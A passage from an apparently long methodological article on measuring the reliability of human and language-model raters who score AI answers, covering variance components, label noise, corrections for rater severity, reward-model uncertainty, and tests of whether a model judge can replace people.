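| Item quality | 0.50 | The kitchen answer is more accurate than most |
| Rater severity | 0.15 | Maya scores everything lower than Tom does |
| Rater-by-item interaction | 0.25 | Maya always minds wrong colours more than Tom does |
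| Variation between occasions | 0.20 | Maya gives the same answer a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Friday |

The total is 1.10, so item quality accounts for a little under half of the variation in single scores.

A developer with one score per answer can't estimate any of these components separately. It takes two kinds of repetition, several raters for the same answers and several occasions for the same rater:

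1. Maya scores a set of answers twice, far enough apart to forget her first scores. Half the variance of the differences between her two scores is the occasion component, 0.20.
2. Tom scores the same answers. The average gap between him and Maya reflects severity. Half the variance of the differences around that gap is 0.45, which is interaction and occasion variation together. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.25 for the interaction.
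3. Many more raters score these answers. The variance of the raters' averages is the severity component, 0.15.
4. The covariance between two raters' scores is the item component, 0.50.

Real estimates would be less tidy, particularly with few raters. Skipping the first step leaves the interaction mixed with occasional slips. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own design, which has one observation per combination of conditions, so the highest-order interaction can't be separated from residual error.

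The largest variance component can differ between human and model raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI essay markers varied less in severity than human markers but had larger interactions involving the student. With two tasks and two raters, the AI markers were still less reliable, at 0.71 compared with 0.81 for the human markers. Adjusting for severity would probably improve the human scores more than the AI scores.

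### How much more ratings help

Reliability is the share of the variation in the final scores that comes from item quality. Averaging reduces only the sources that differ between the ratings. If the same raters score every answer, severity doesn't affect the ranking, and the reliability for ranking answers is:

reliability = item quality / (item quality + interaction / raters + occasion variation / ratings)

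With one rating per answer, the ratio is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.20), or 0.53. When the final score has to clear a fixed pass mark, or each answer gets different raters, differences in rater severity also count as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* calls the error without severity relative and the error with severity absolute.

| Ratings of each answer | Ranking, same raters throughout | Fixed pass mark |
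|---|---|---|
| One | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Five by one rater | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| One each by five raters | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Asking one rater five times averages out her random errors but not her personal preferences. Even with unlimited ratings from her, reliability for ranking could reach only 0.67, compared with 0.69 for two raters giving one rating each. A developer with money for more ratings should usually spend it on more raters, apart from the repeats needed to estimate the variance components.

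The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for additional raters without using the variance components. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked this on a well-known set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had scored for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. They also collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair, and the averages from the two rounds agreed at 0.94. The formula predicted the improvement well from only two ratings per pair.

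Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often publish the reliability of single ratings for datasets that contain only averages, which makes the data look less reliable than they are. They recommend reporting the reliability of the averages as well, since the lower, single-rating figure describes the labelling process and the higher figure describes the data that people use.

### What a direct comparison removes

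When Maya compares two answers herself, her strictness cancels out. If she takes half a point off every answer, the difference between the two stays the same. This is a good reason to collect preferences instead of scores when annotators differ a lot in strictness.

Maya's interaction doesn't cancel, because it differs between the two answers. If one answer gets a colour wrong and the other gets a clock wrong, her particular dislike of colour errors counts against only the first. A dislike of long answers would cancel only if both answers were equally long.

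In the invented example, removing severity helps only slightly. If the components follow normal distributions, one annotator comparing two randomly chosen answers picks the better one 76% of the time. If two annotators score one answer each and the developer compares the scores, the better answer scores higher 74% of the time. Averaging the scores of five annotators who each see both answers identifies the better one 87% of the time.

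Real preference pairs are often harder to judge than randomly chosen ones because both answers respond to the same prompt and may be about equally good. If the noise stayed the same but the variance of the true differences were 0.2 instead of 1.0, one annotator would be right only 64% of the time.

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that annotators can be less consistent when they compare items than when they judge them one at a time. Krippendorff's alpha for five annotators labelling AI-generated videos was 0.49 when they passed or failed single videos and 0.35 when they compared two. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to pairs of similar quality, which force annotators to break ties. They therefore collected pass/fail labels and built training pairs by matching a passed video with a failed one, often from a different prompt. The result doesn't settle which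 format suits written answers. Landesberg's model judge agreed with the reference more often when it compared answers directly, partly because scoring them separately produced many ties.

### Errors that all raters share

The item component reflects whatever raters agree on, which may not be accuracy. If every rater gives polished descriptions an extra half point, that half point is treated as item quality because it doesn't vary between raters.

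Suppose that only 0.30 of the 0.50 reflects accuracy and the other 0.20 reflects a shared liking for polish that is unrelated to accuracy. Five raters still have a reliability of 0.85, but accuracy accounts for only 51% of the variation in their average scores. With unlimited raters, that share would rise only to 60%. The ratings would look the same if all 0.50 reflected accuracy.

Finding an error that a group of raters shares takes information from outside the group. Planted errors and experts who check the photographs can provide it, and a second group of raters may also help. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates the quality of the same summaries separately from human and model ratings. If two such sets of estimates differ by more than noise can explain, either the groups are judging different things or the raters in at least one group share a tendency that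 their agreement with each other hides. Matching estimates don't rule out a mistake that both groups make.

### What noisy labels do to a benchmark

Benchmark labels come from raters, so some of them are wrong. Let a be a judge's true accuracy on preference pairs and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the label errors are equally likely in either direction and independent of the judge's errors, then:

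measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a judge's true accuracy is a = 0.90, the label error rate is e = 0.10, and their errors are independent. The judge and the label are both right on 0.81 of pairs, and both wrong, and therefore matching, on another 0.01, so measured accuracy is 0.82. Even a perfect judge would score only 0.90, because it would disagree with every wrong label.

This kind of noise keeps judges in the right order but narrows the gaps between their scores. Judges with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85 would score 0.82 and 0.78, so a gap of five percentage points shrinks to four. If both judge the same pairs, the benchmark needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to detect the difference as clearly as it would without the noise.

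A developer who knows e can recover the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The judge's true accuracy here is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90. If annotators err independently at the same rate, e, we can calculate e from how often they agree. For example, two annotators who are each wrong 10% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs. Taking the majority label from three such annotators cuts the error rate to 2.8% and raises the judge's measured accuracy to 88%.

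Shared errors break both calculations. Without the independence assumption, measured accuracy is a − e + 2b, where b is the share of pairs on which the judge and the label are both wrong. For the same judge and the same 10% of bad labels, the score depends entirely on the overlap:

| Overlap between the judge's errors and the label errors | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% |
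| As much as chance would produce | 0.01 | 82% |
| Half of them | 0.05 | 90% |
| All of them | 0.10 | 100% |

A more accurate judge can therefore rank below a less accurate one. A judge that is right 95% of the time but never repeats the annotators' mistakes would score 85%, while one that is right 90% of the time and shares half of its mistakes with them would score 90%. A reward model trained on labels from the same annotators seems especially likely to benefit, because training rewards it for copying their habits.

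Some errors overlap without any shared habit, because certain pairs are hard for everyone. If all the errors fall on the harder half of the pairs, where the judge and the labels are each wrong 20% of the time, measured accuracy is 84% even though the errors are independent within that half. The correction formula would then put the judge's true accuracy at 92.5%, when it is actually 90%.

Graded scores have a similar ceiling. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the highest correlation that any predictor of quality can expect with people's average scores:

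highest correlation = √[ (variance of the averages − vote variance / votes per item) / variance of the averages ]

Vote variance is how much people's scores for one item vary around their average. Pieper and Voran give the figures needed to calculate correlation ceilings for 18 tests of speech, image and video quality. The formula gives ceilings from about 0.86 to 0.99. The lowest is for a speech test with 3.5 votes per recording. One image test with about ten votes per image has a ceiling of 0.97, which would fall to 0.79 with a single vote. A model judge that correlates 0.75 with single human ratings could therefore be close to the limit.

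The derivation assumes that the average of enough votes equals the true quality. Pieper and Voran call this axiom "simple and very defensible", which seems fair when the question is how good a video looks. It is less safe when the question is whether a kettle is red, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that annotators share. A judge that makes the same mistake can also correlate better with the annotators' averages than a judge that answers correctly.

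### Correcting for individual raters

Researchers who test video quality have estimated rater effects for years. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, give each viewer two numbers:

score = true quality + viewer's bias + viewer's inconsistency × random noise

Bias is severity with the sign reversed. Each video's quality is estimated by subtracting each viewer's bias from their scores, then weighting each viewer by one over the square of their inconsistency. A viewer whose scores scatter by half a point counts four times as much as one whose scores scatter by a full point.

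On 22 public datasets, this model fitted the scores better than plain averages or two standard screening methods, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In one dataset, a software fault had scrambled the scores of four viewers. The standard methods rejected only three of them, while the model estimated that all four were highly inconsistent and gave their scores little weight.

Li, Bampis and colleagues explain that the method can't detect a bias that all viewers share. The predicted scores stay the same if you add a point to every video's quality and subtract one from every viewer's bias, so the researchers set the average bias to zero.

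This model's inconsistency term combines interaction with occasional slips, so a viewer with unusual but stable tastes loses influence just as a careless one does. This is a problem for people who want to use the model on AI answers. An earlier version, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (Li and Bampis, 2016), also estimates how ambiguous each video's content is, which avoids attributing all the disagreement about difficult material to viewers. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) applies this family of methods to computer-generated people in virtual reality.

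Educational testers use a different correction, item response theory, which models the probability of each possible rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted one such model, the many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of text summaries. It compares adjacent points on the scale:

log-odds of the higher rating = quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater's severity − threshold for that step

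Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 gives the higher of the two ratings 82% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 gives it 50% of the time. The thresholds can differ between raters, so the model can also be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

The data came from OpenAI's early work on training summarizers with human feedback. Fifteen raters scored summaries from 19 sources, including several models and human writers, on four seven-point scales. Three raters were mostly strict, and three were consistently lenient. One of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, two models trained without human feedback ranked above the other models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including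 the human writers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models because lenient raters scored some and harsh raters scored others. This is puzzling because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's scores, and differences in severity should have largely cancelled out. The ranking had also begun to change under a simpler statistical model with no rater effects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their statistical model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate one for all the sources together. Separate fits may not share a common zero point, which could by itself reorder the sources. They call the work a proof of concept, and without an outside check on the summaries, nobody can say which ranking is better.

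Any correction for rater severity requires overlap in the items raters score, as the scores for the audio-visual agent did. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend collecting several ratings per answer and having raters share items across the whole set. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that AI benchmark data often differ from the human testing data for which these methods were designed.

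*VetScore* (2026) applies the same model to claims in answers about animal health, separating how harmful a claim could be from how sensitive each annotator is to harm. Estimates like these could weight errors in a location-based score, so that a mistake about a lit hob counts for more than one about the colour of a kettle.

### How noise affects reward training

Random errors in preference labels mostly shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. Suppose 95% of careful people would prefer the blue-kettle answer. A Bradley–Terry model that fits this share exactly scores that answer 2.94 higher than the other. If a random 10% of the labels are reversed, only 86% favour the blue-kettle answer, and the model still scores it higher, but by 1.82.

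Disagreement shrinks the lead as well. If 60% of people prefer one answer, the fitted lead is 0.41 whether everyone finds the two nearly equal or two camps have strong, opposite preferences. The usual assumption behind this, described in *RewardUQ* (2026), is that each answer has one exact reward and all the randomness is in the label.

Some newer reward models predict a variance for each answer along with its average reward. The difficulty is that preferences alone don't determine both. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a model in which the probability of preferring answer 1 is

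Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where r is an answer's average reward and s its standard deviation. Multiplying every r and every s by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), which trains a similar model for image generation, points out a further limit. One comparison tells the model only about the sum of the two variances, and can't show which answer people disagree about.

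Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether it exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, an answer that exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds the low one only 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, the average remains 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

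They tested this on four text datasets in which annotators had often disagreed. After training on one of them, HelpSteer3, a small ordinary model scored 79.4% on a standard benchmark. A model that predicted variances without the extra labels scored 78.7%, and three versions with the labels scored between 79.9% and 83.8%. But with a different training set and benchmark, one version with the labels scored 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

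Separating the variance may not have caused the gains. The extra labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek judges, so the new models also learned from a second source of judgments about which answers were good. Those labels also don't record how people's judgments differ. Asking several annotators whether each answer meets the two thresholds would test the idea better.

A rater's reliability may also depend on the situation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies the difference in reward by a factor that depends on the rater's context. A factor near zero makes the choice almost random, and a negative factor makes the rater tend to pick the worse answer. An annotator who cooks might have a high factor for kitchens and a low one for engines.

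### When the rater's condition changes

Maya's good and bad days belong to the occasion component and mostly average out. But if a whole team spends the afternoon looking at upsetting photographs, their ratings may shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that shift. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that this could distort training labels, and that raters under prolonged strain might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

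A hypothetical example shows how a shift in some raters' judgments could affect a model trained on their labels. Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters in an altered state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. Preference for those answers across all labels then rises by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits this scores them 0.12 higher than the alternatives. Reinforcement learning usually penalises straying from the original model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / penalty strength), so an assumed strength of 0.1 would more than triple those odds.

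Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the 3-point shift. If raters who work together also have correlated judgments, the shift is harder to measure. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

This is all a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have found the effect in any real preference data, and most of the evidence about strain comes from content moderation, which is a different kind of work. They propose looking for drift within sessions and for changes after exposure to disturbing material, while controlling for changes in topic, model and rubric. A developer could test for the effect fairly cheaply by mixing the same small set of answers into raters' work at different hours and in different weeks. If the scores for those answers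 move together across the team, averaging over raters won't remove the drift.

### Disagreement that may not be error

Variance decomposition treats rater-by-item interaction as noise when the goal is to rank items. This is reasonable when raters judge a claim about a kettle's colour, since someone can check the photograph, but it is harder to defend when they judge whether an image is harmful.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings for DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the images that AI systems made from them. The 637 raters came from 30 groups defined by gender, age band and ethnicity. Each image received about 32 ratings of how harmful it was to the rater personally and how harmful others might find it.

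A single rating had a reliability of only 0.24, partly because the team chose images on which trained safety raters had already disagreed, which excluded clear cases that would have raised the figure. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 32 such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.9. A developer could truthfully report that higher figure even if averaging had discarded a real difference between groups of people.

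The average differences between groups were small. A randomly chosen woman gave a higher personal harm score than a randomly chosen man 55% of the time, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater 57% of the time. If the scores were roughly normal, 57% would correspond to a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference between Black and white raters would explain less than 2% of the variation in their scores. Both differences shrank when raters estimated how harmful others would find the image.

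Groups can still differ strongly over particular images. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Among the 450 images tagged for bias, they found 24 to 28 that Black, Latinx or South Asian raters would probably flag and the remaining raters would probably pass. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so some of these cases may be due to chance. However, young Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

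The choice of raters also affects what counts as a missed problem. The trained safety raters and two automatic classifiers missed many more of the bias problems that DIVE's raters flagged than of the sexually explicit ones. A benchmark labelled only by the trained raters would have used their shared view as the ground truth.

Some disagreement comes from people who have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often produce an answer because the task demands one, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. In two human-feedback datasets, the researchers found that inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100.

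That is a large effect, but removing the same number of annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so the full 18.6% can't be attributed to inconsistency. Dropping inconsistent annotators can also remove a viewpoint if they come disproportionately from one group.

Repeat ratings can help distinguish a rater's stable view from noise. If a rater calls an image harmful in both March and May, while most others call it harmless both times, her rating probably reflects her view. If she changes her answer, the rating is closer to noise. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeat ratings miss differences in how annotators interpret a term. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean supportive will both look perfectly consistent, so someone has to ask them what they meant.

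## Whether a model can be treated as a reader

The fourth premise was that an analyst can treat a model as a reader. Whether this works depends on what the developer wants to conclude. Suppose a model judge checks a few hundred answers like the kitchen answer and does well. That result could support three different claims, and each needs different data:

| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| This model does well on new answers | One model's verdicts on many answers, and a reference standard |
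| Judges of this kind do well | Verdicts from several models on the same answers, and a reference standard |
| This model can replace a human rater | The model's verdicts and several people's verdicts on the same answers |

The first claim treats the model as a fixed reader, so uncertainty comes only from the choice of answers. If a reward model is right on 80% of 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. That interval applies to new pairs of the same kind, but not to the developer's next model. The second claim treats the models as random readers, a sample from a larger group. The third compares the model with people.

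### Repeat readings and new readers

An investigator can vary a model judge in at least four ways. Here, a family is one developer's line of models, such as Claude or Gemini.

| What changes | What it tests | Nearest thing in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Random variation in the model's output | The same radiologist reads the film again |
| The wording of the prompt | Sensitivity to equivalent instructions | The same radiologist gets a reworded form |
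| The version | Changes in the developer's training | A radiologist returns after more training |
| The family | Differences in data and methods between developers | A radiologist trained at another hospital |

Only a model from a different family comes close to being a new reader. Repeated runs of one model share the same training, so a mistake that comes from that training will tend to appear in all of them. A reward model that outputs a number usually gives the same number each time it scores the same input, and rerunning it then adds no information.

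A brain MRI study shows how easily repeat readings by the same reader can be mistaken for readings by different readers. In *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, Patel and Liu (2026) trained a system to write reports on changes in a patient's brain between two scans. To compare two versions of the system, they had eight readers rate 100 reports, covering 50 patients, on a scale of 1 to 5. Two readers rated each report independently. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98, matched exactly 92% of the time and never differed by more than a point.

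All eight readers were the same model, Claude Opus 5.5. Without seeing the scans, each compared the new report with one that a radiologist had written.

The 0.98 agreement mainly shows that Claude Opus 5.5 gives stable ratings. If two radiologists agreed this closely, other radiologists would probably agree with them too. But if the model tends to overlook a certain kind of omission, all eight readers probably overlook it. The stability also depends on the task. When Patel and Liu had the same model judge only whether reports described changes correctly, repeat ratings matched exactly 80% to 86% of the time.

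Patel and Liu state that their readers are language models and that they plan a study with radiologists. But someone else might run an MRMC analysis on such data and treat the eight readers as random. That analysis would find almost no variation between readers, so its confidence interval would be about as narrow as for one fixed reader. The interval would appear to cover new readers, although the study had only one reader.

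In *BrainTRACE* (2026), another study of brain scans, two neuroradiologists and a model judge each graded 60 steps of AI-written reasoning. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.82 between the two neuroradiologists. Between the judge and each neuroradiologist, it was 0.74 and 0.65.

The gap was wider for critical errors. The published rates imply that the judge flagged 15 steps and that both neuroradiologists agreed with all 15. But the neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28 steps, so the judge missed about half of the critical errors each of them found. Its threshold for flagging an error was much higher, and running it again with the same prompt would probably not have changed that. The comparison is small, since the 60 steps came from only ten cases.

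Some reliability statistics are even less informative about a judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. A standard measure of how consistently the ten verdicts rank the answers was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for perfectly correct verdicts on the same answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. With only one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges or prompts to measure, so a statistic like this mostly describes the answers and the checklist.

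### How much prompts, versions and families matter

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses generalizability theory to separate these sources of variation. In its simulated data, three imaginary models score 120 short texts by English learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each, for 7,200 ratings in all.

Repeated runs of the same model and prompt agree closely, with an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. But a single rating has a reliability of only 0.74 if other models and prompt wordings would have been equally acceptable. Five such runs raise that to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

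Using all three models and all four wordings once each gives 0.93 if the models are treated as random and 0.98 if they are treated as fixed. The fixed figure is higher because it counts the three models' preferences, both shared and individual, as part of what the study is meant to measure. The variances were chosen for the tutorial, so these numbers illustrate the method but don't measure how much real models differ.

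For real models, the most thorough evidence comes from essay marking, which again involves only text. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each. Only eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, because one provider restricted access to its model partway through the study.

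The models differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest 189 points below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who looked only at correlation would have missed the difference. On the English essays, the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Eleven models would be expected to spread more than two people, but their standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the value estimated from the two people.

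The variation in the Portuguese scores breaks down like this:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Essay and topic | 60% |
| Model severity | 17% |
| Models ranking essays differently | 15% |
| Differences between runs | 8% |

With these components, one score from one model has a reliability of 0.72 for ranking essays. Unlimited runs of that model would raise it only to 0.80, while one run from each of three models would give 0.89. These results support the simulated tutorial's advice to spread ratings over models. The sampling temperature that Sunkavalli chose accounted for between 38% and 100% of the 8% for runs, depending on the model.

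Rewording the scoring guide changed the models' order of severity only slightly in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but considerably in English (0.56).

Switching to a new version of a model could change the scores as much as switching to a different model family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance could explain. A school that switched versions between two year groups could mistake the resulting shift in scores for a difference between the students. For four of the five changes, having both versions score the same 20 essays would reveal the shift at least 86% of the time.

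Sunkavalli also looked for a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities, and considers it unresolved how models compare with people. When models marked the same English essays as the two human raters, on the same criteria, none showed more halo than the more affected human. The planned comparison had suggested that models were at or above the human range, but it compared models marking Portuguese essays with people marking English ones.

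Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect, from 0.31 to 0.16. A multimodal judge that scores accuracy, detail and style in one response could have the same problem, and developers could try the same remedy. Nobody seems to have run a comparable audit of judges that work with images.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Adding model families helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If three judges all make the same mistakes, a majority vote corrects none of them. Partial overlap also limits the benefit. If the errors of every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten judges would reduce noise only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

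For images, the evidence is indirect. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how strongly six vision-language models responded to changes in an image, such as a blurred region. Models tended to be unresponsive on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.51 within model families and 0.37 between them. In the three pairs of models examined more closely, two of which were from different families, both models were most often wrong on questions where neither responded much to the image.

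This suggests that a model from a second family is a better check than a second version from the same family, but not an independent one. The correlations are for responsiveness to the image, so they can't serve as error correlations in the calculation above. On one of the three benchmarks, the family made almost no difference (0.59 against 0.54). The models were also answering questions rather than judging answers, and some of the overlap may reflect hard images.

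Multimodal RewardBench 2 can't provide more direct evidence, because its team discarded the pairs on which almost all of its model judges agreed, whether those judges were right or wrong.

With text, model judges seem to differ more in how they weight an answer's qualities than in which qualities they detect. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Two judges picked the same overall winner 74% of the time, but agreed 88% of the time on narrower questions, such as which answer was more specific. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the narrower questions. The 86% figure excludes two judges that strongly favoured an answer for its position.

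Agreement was lower on facts. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. In the other cases at least one judge was presumably wrong, so the judges don't make all the same factual errors. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use several model families to check claims about images, although checking a detail in a photograph, such as the colour of a kettle, is a different skill.

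### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Radiologists face a similar question when they want to replace a scan with a quicker one and have no biopsy to show which is right. Obuchowski, who helped develop the main MRMC method, also described a way to test whether two imaging methods are interchangeable. As *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* explains, the investigator measures how well readers agree with one another when they all use the standard method, then how well a reader using the new method agrees with a reader using the standard one. The new method can replace the standard if it adds little disagreement and the disagreements are of a similar kind.

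*MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* subtracts the second agreement rate from the first and gets a confidence interval for the difference by repeatedly resampling the patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two annotators give the same verdict on 88% of AI answers, and an annotator and a model judge do so on 85%, a difference of 3 percentage points. If the developer decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 5 points, the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies below 5.

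The equivalence limit has to be set in advance because it largely decides the result. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views for measuring an angle in children's hips, set its limit at 3 degrees beforehand. In most such studies, people read both kinds of image. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* is closer to treating a model as a reader, because it applies an interchangeability index to software that takes the measurements itself.

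AI researchers have developed a similar test. In the alternative annotator test of Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The analyst then does the following:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Tom.
2. For each item, check whether Tom or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
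3. Test whether the model's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than Tom's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

One of their datasets consists of skin-lesion images that six trained annotators had scored for five features. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators, while GPT-4o beat none. All the models passed the test on features that involve colour but struggled with shape. These models are old, but this difference suggests testing each kind of claim separately, since a judge might be able to replace people in checking the colour of a kettle but not the layout of a kitchen.

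The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for chance.

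The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets, including five of images and one of video. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Passes rose to 95 with whichever prompt worked best for each model, but that figure is optimistic because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results.

Flickr8k-Expert, in which experts rate how well captions fit photographs, is probably the dataset most like checking an AI answer. No model passed. The experts' alpha was 0.87, so the allowed drop was about 0.013, and even the best model lowered alpha by about 0.02. The models came close, and a developer who allowed a larger drop might accept them.

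Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. For two sets of preferences between generated images, human alpha was 0.12, which raises the allowed drop to about 0.09. In simulations, random labels could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

All these tests use agreement with people as the standard, so a model scores higher when it shares the annotators' mistakes, as it would on a benchmark with noisy labels. Calderon and colleagues show that, for labels in fixed categories, a judge that always reproduces the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure.

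This may matter less when annotators are usually right. Omar and colleagues had independent labels for one set of small photographs, on which people were 94% accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. For factual claims, though, a developer can plant errors and count how many the model and the people catch, without measuring agreement.

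### When a model seems to beat the people

Many studies compare a model's agreement with a majority or median label against people's agreement with one another, which gives the model an easier target. If the model and every annotator are right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, two annotators agree 68% of the time, but the model agrees with the majority of three annotators 74% of the time. The model then appears 6 points better than the annotators, although it is equally accurate.

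He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this problem in three sets of human ratings of software text. One set contains commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. On the messages that divided the raters, GPT-4's judgments of how well a message explained the change had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human rating, while the raters had an alpha of only 0.40 with one another. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other raters, the human alpha rose to 0.57, and the remaining gap between GPT-4 and the humans could easily be due to chance.

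A second problem arises when an investigator selects items because two people disagreed about them. Those two will naturally agree poorly on that set, and almost anyone else will look better. GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging whether contested code summaries covered the content, but when He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, that person showed a similar lead.

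Across all items, people agreed with one another more than the judges agreed with them in all nine comparisons, and chance could explain only one of the nine gaps. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. The data are all text, but majority labels are just as common in benchmarks with images. Anyone who reports that a multimodal judge matches people should score the people the same way, by comparing each person with the majority of the others.

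### If there is no population of models

The claim about judges in general assumes that the tested models are a sample from some larger group, which is hard to define. A few companies make most of the models and train them on overlapping data, and next year's models may use new methods. Nobody can sample at random from models that don't exist yet, whereas a developer can at least recruit more crowdworkers through the same website.

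The objection is largely right, and having few models makes the problem worse. In the simulated tutorial, the estimated variance in severity between models was 0.077, but with only three models the 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. An analyst can technically treat three models as random readers but can infer very little about a fourth.

An analysis that treats the models as fixed avoids the problem and is often enough. For example, a developer choosing between five available judges can test all five and does not need to generalise to other models.

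Fixed models can also support a broader statement if their results all go in the same direction. In Sunkavalli's study, all 11 models marked the English essays more harshly than the trained raters did, on all four essay sets. This makes it seem likely that a twelfth model would be harsh too, but a result about 11 fixed models doesn't give a probability for that.

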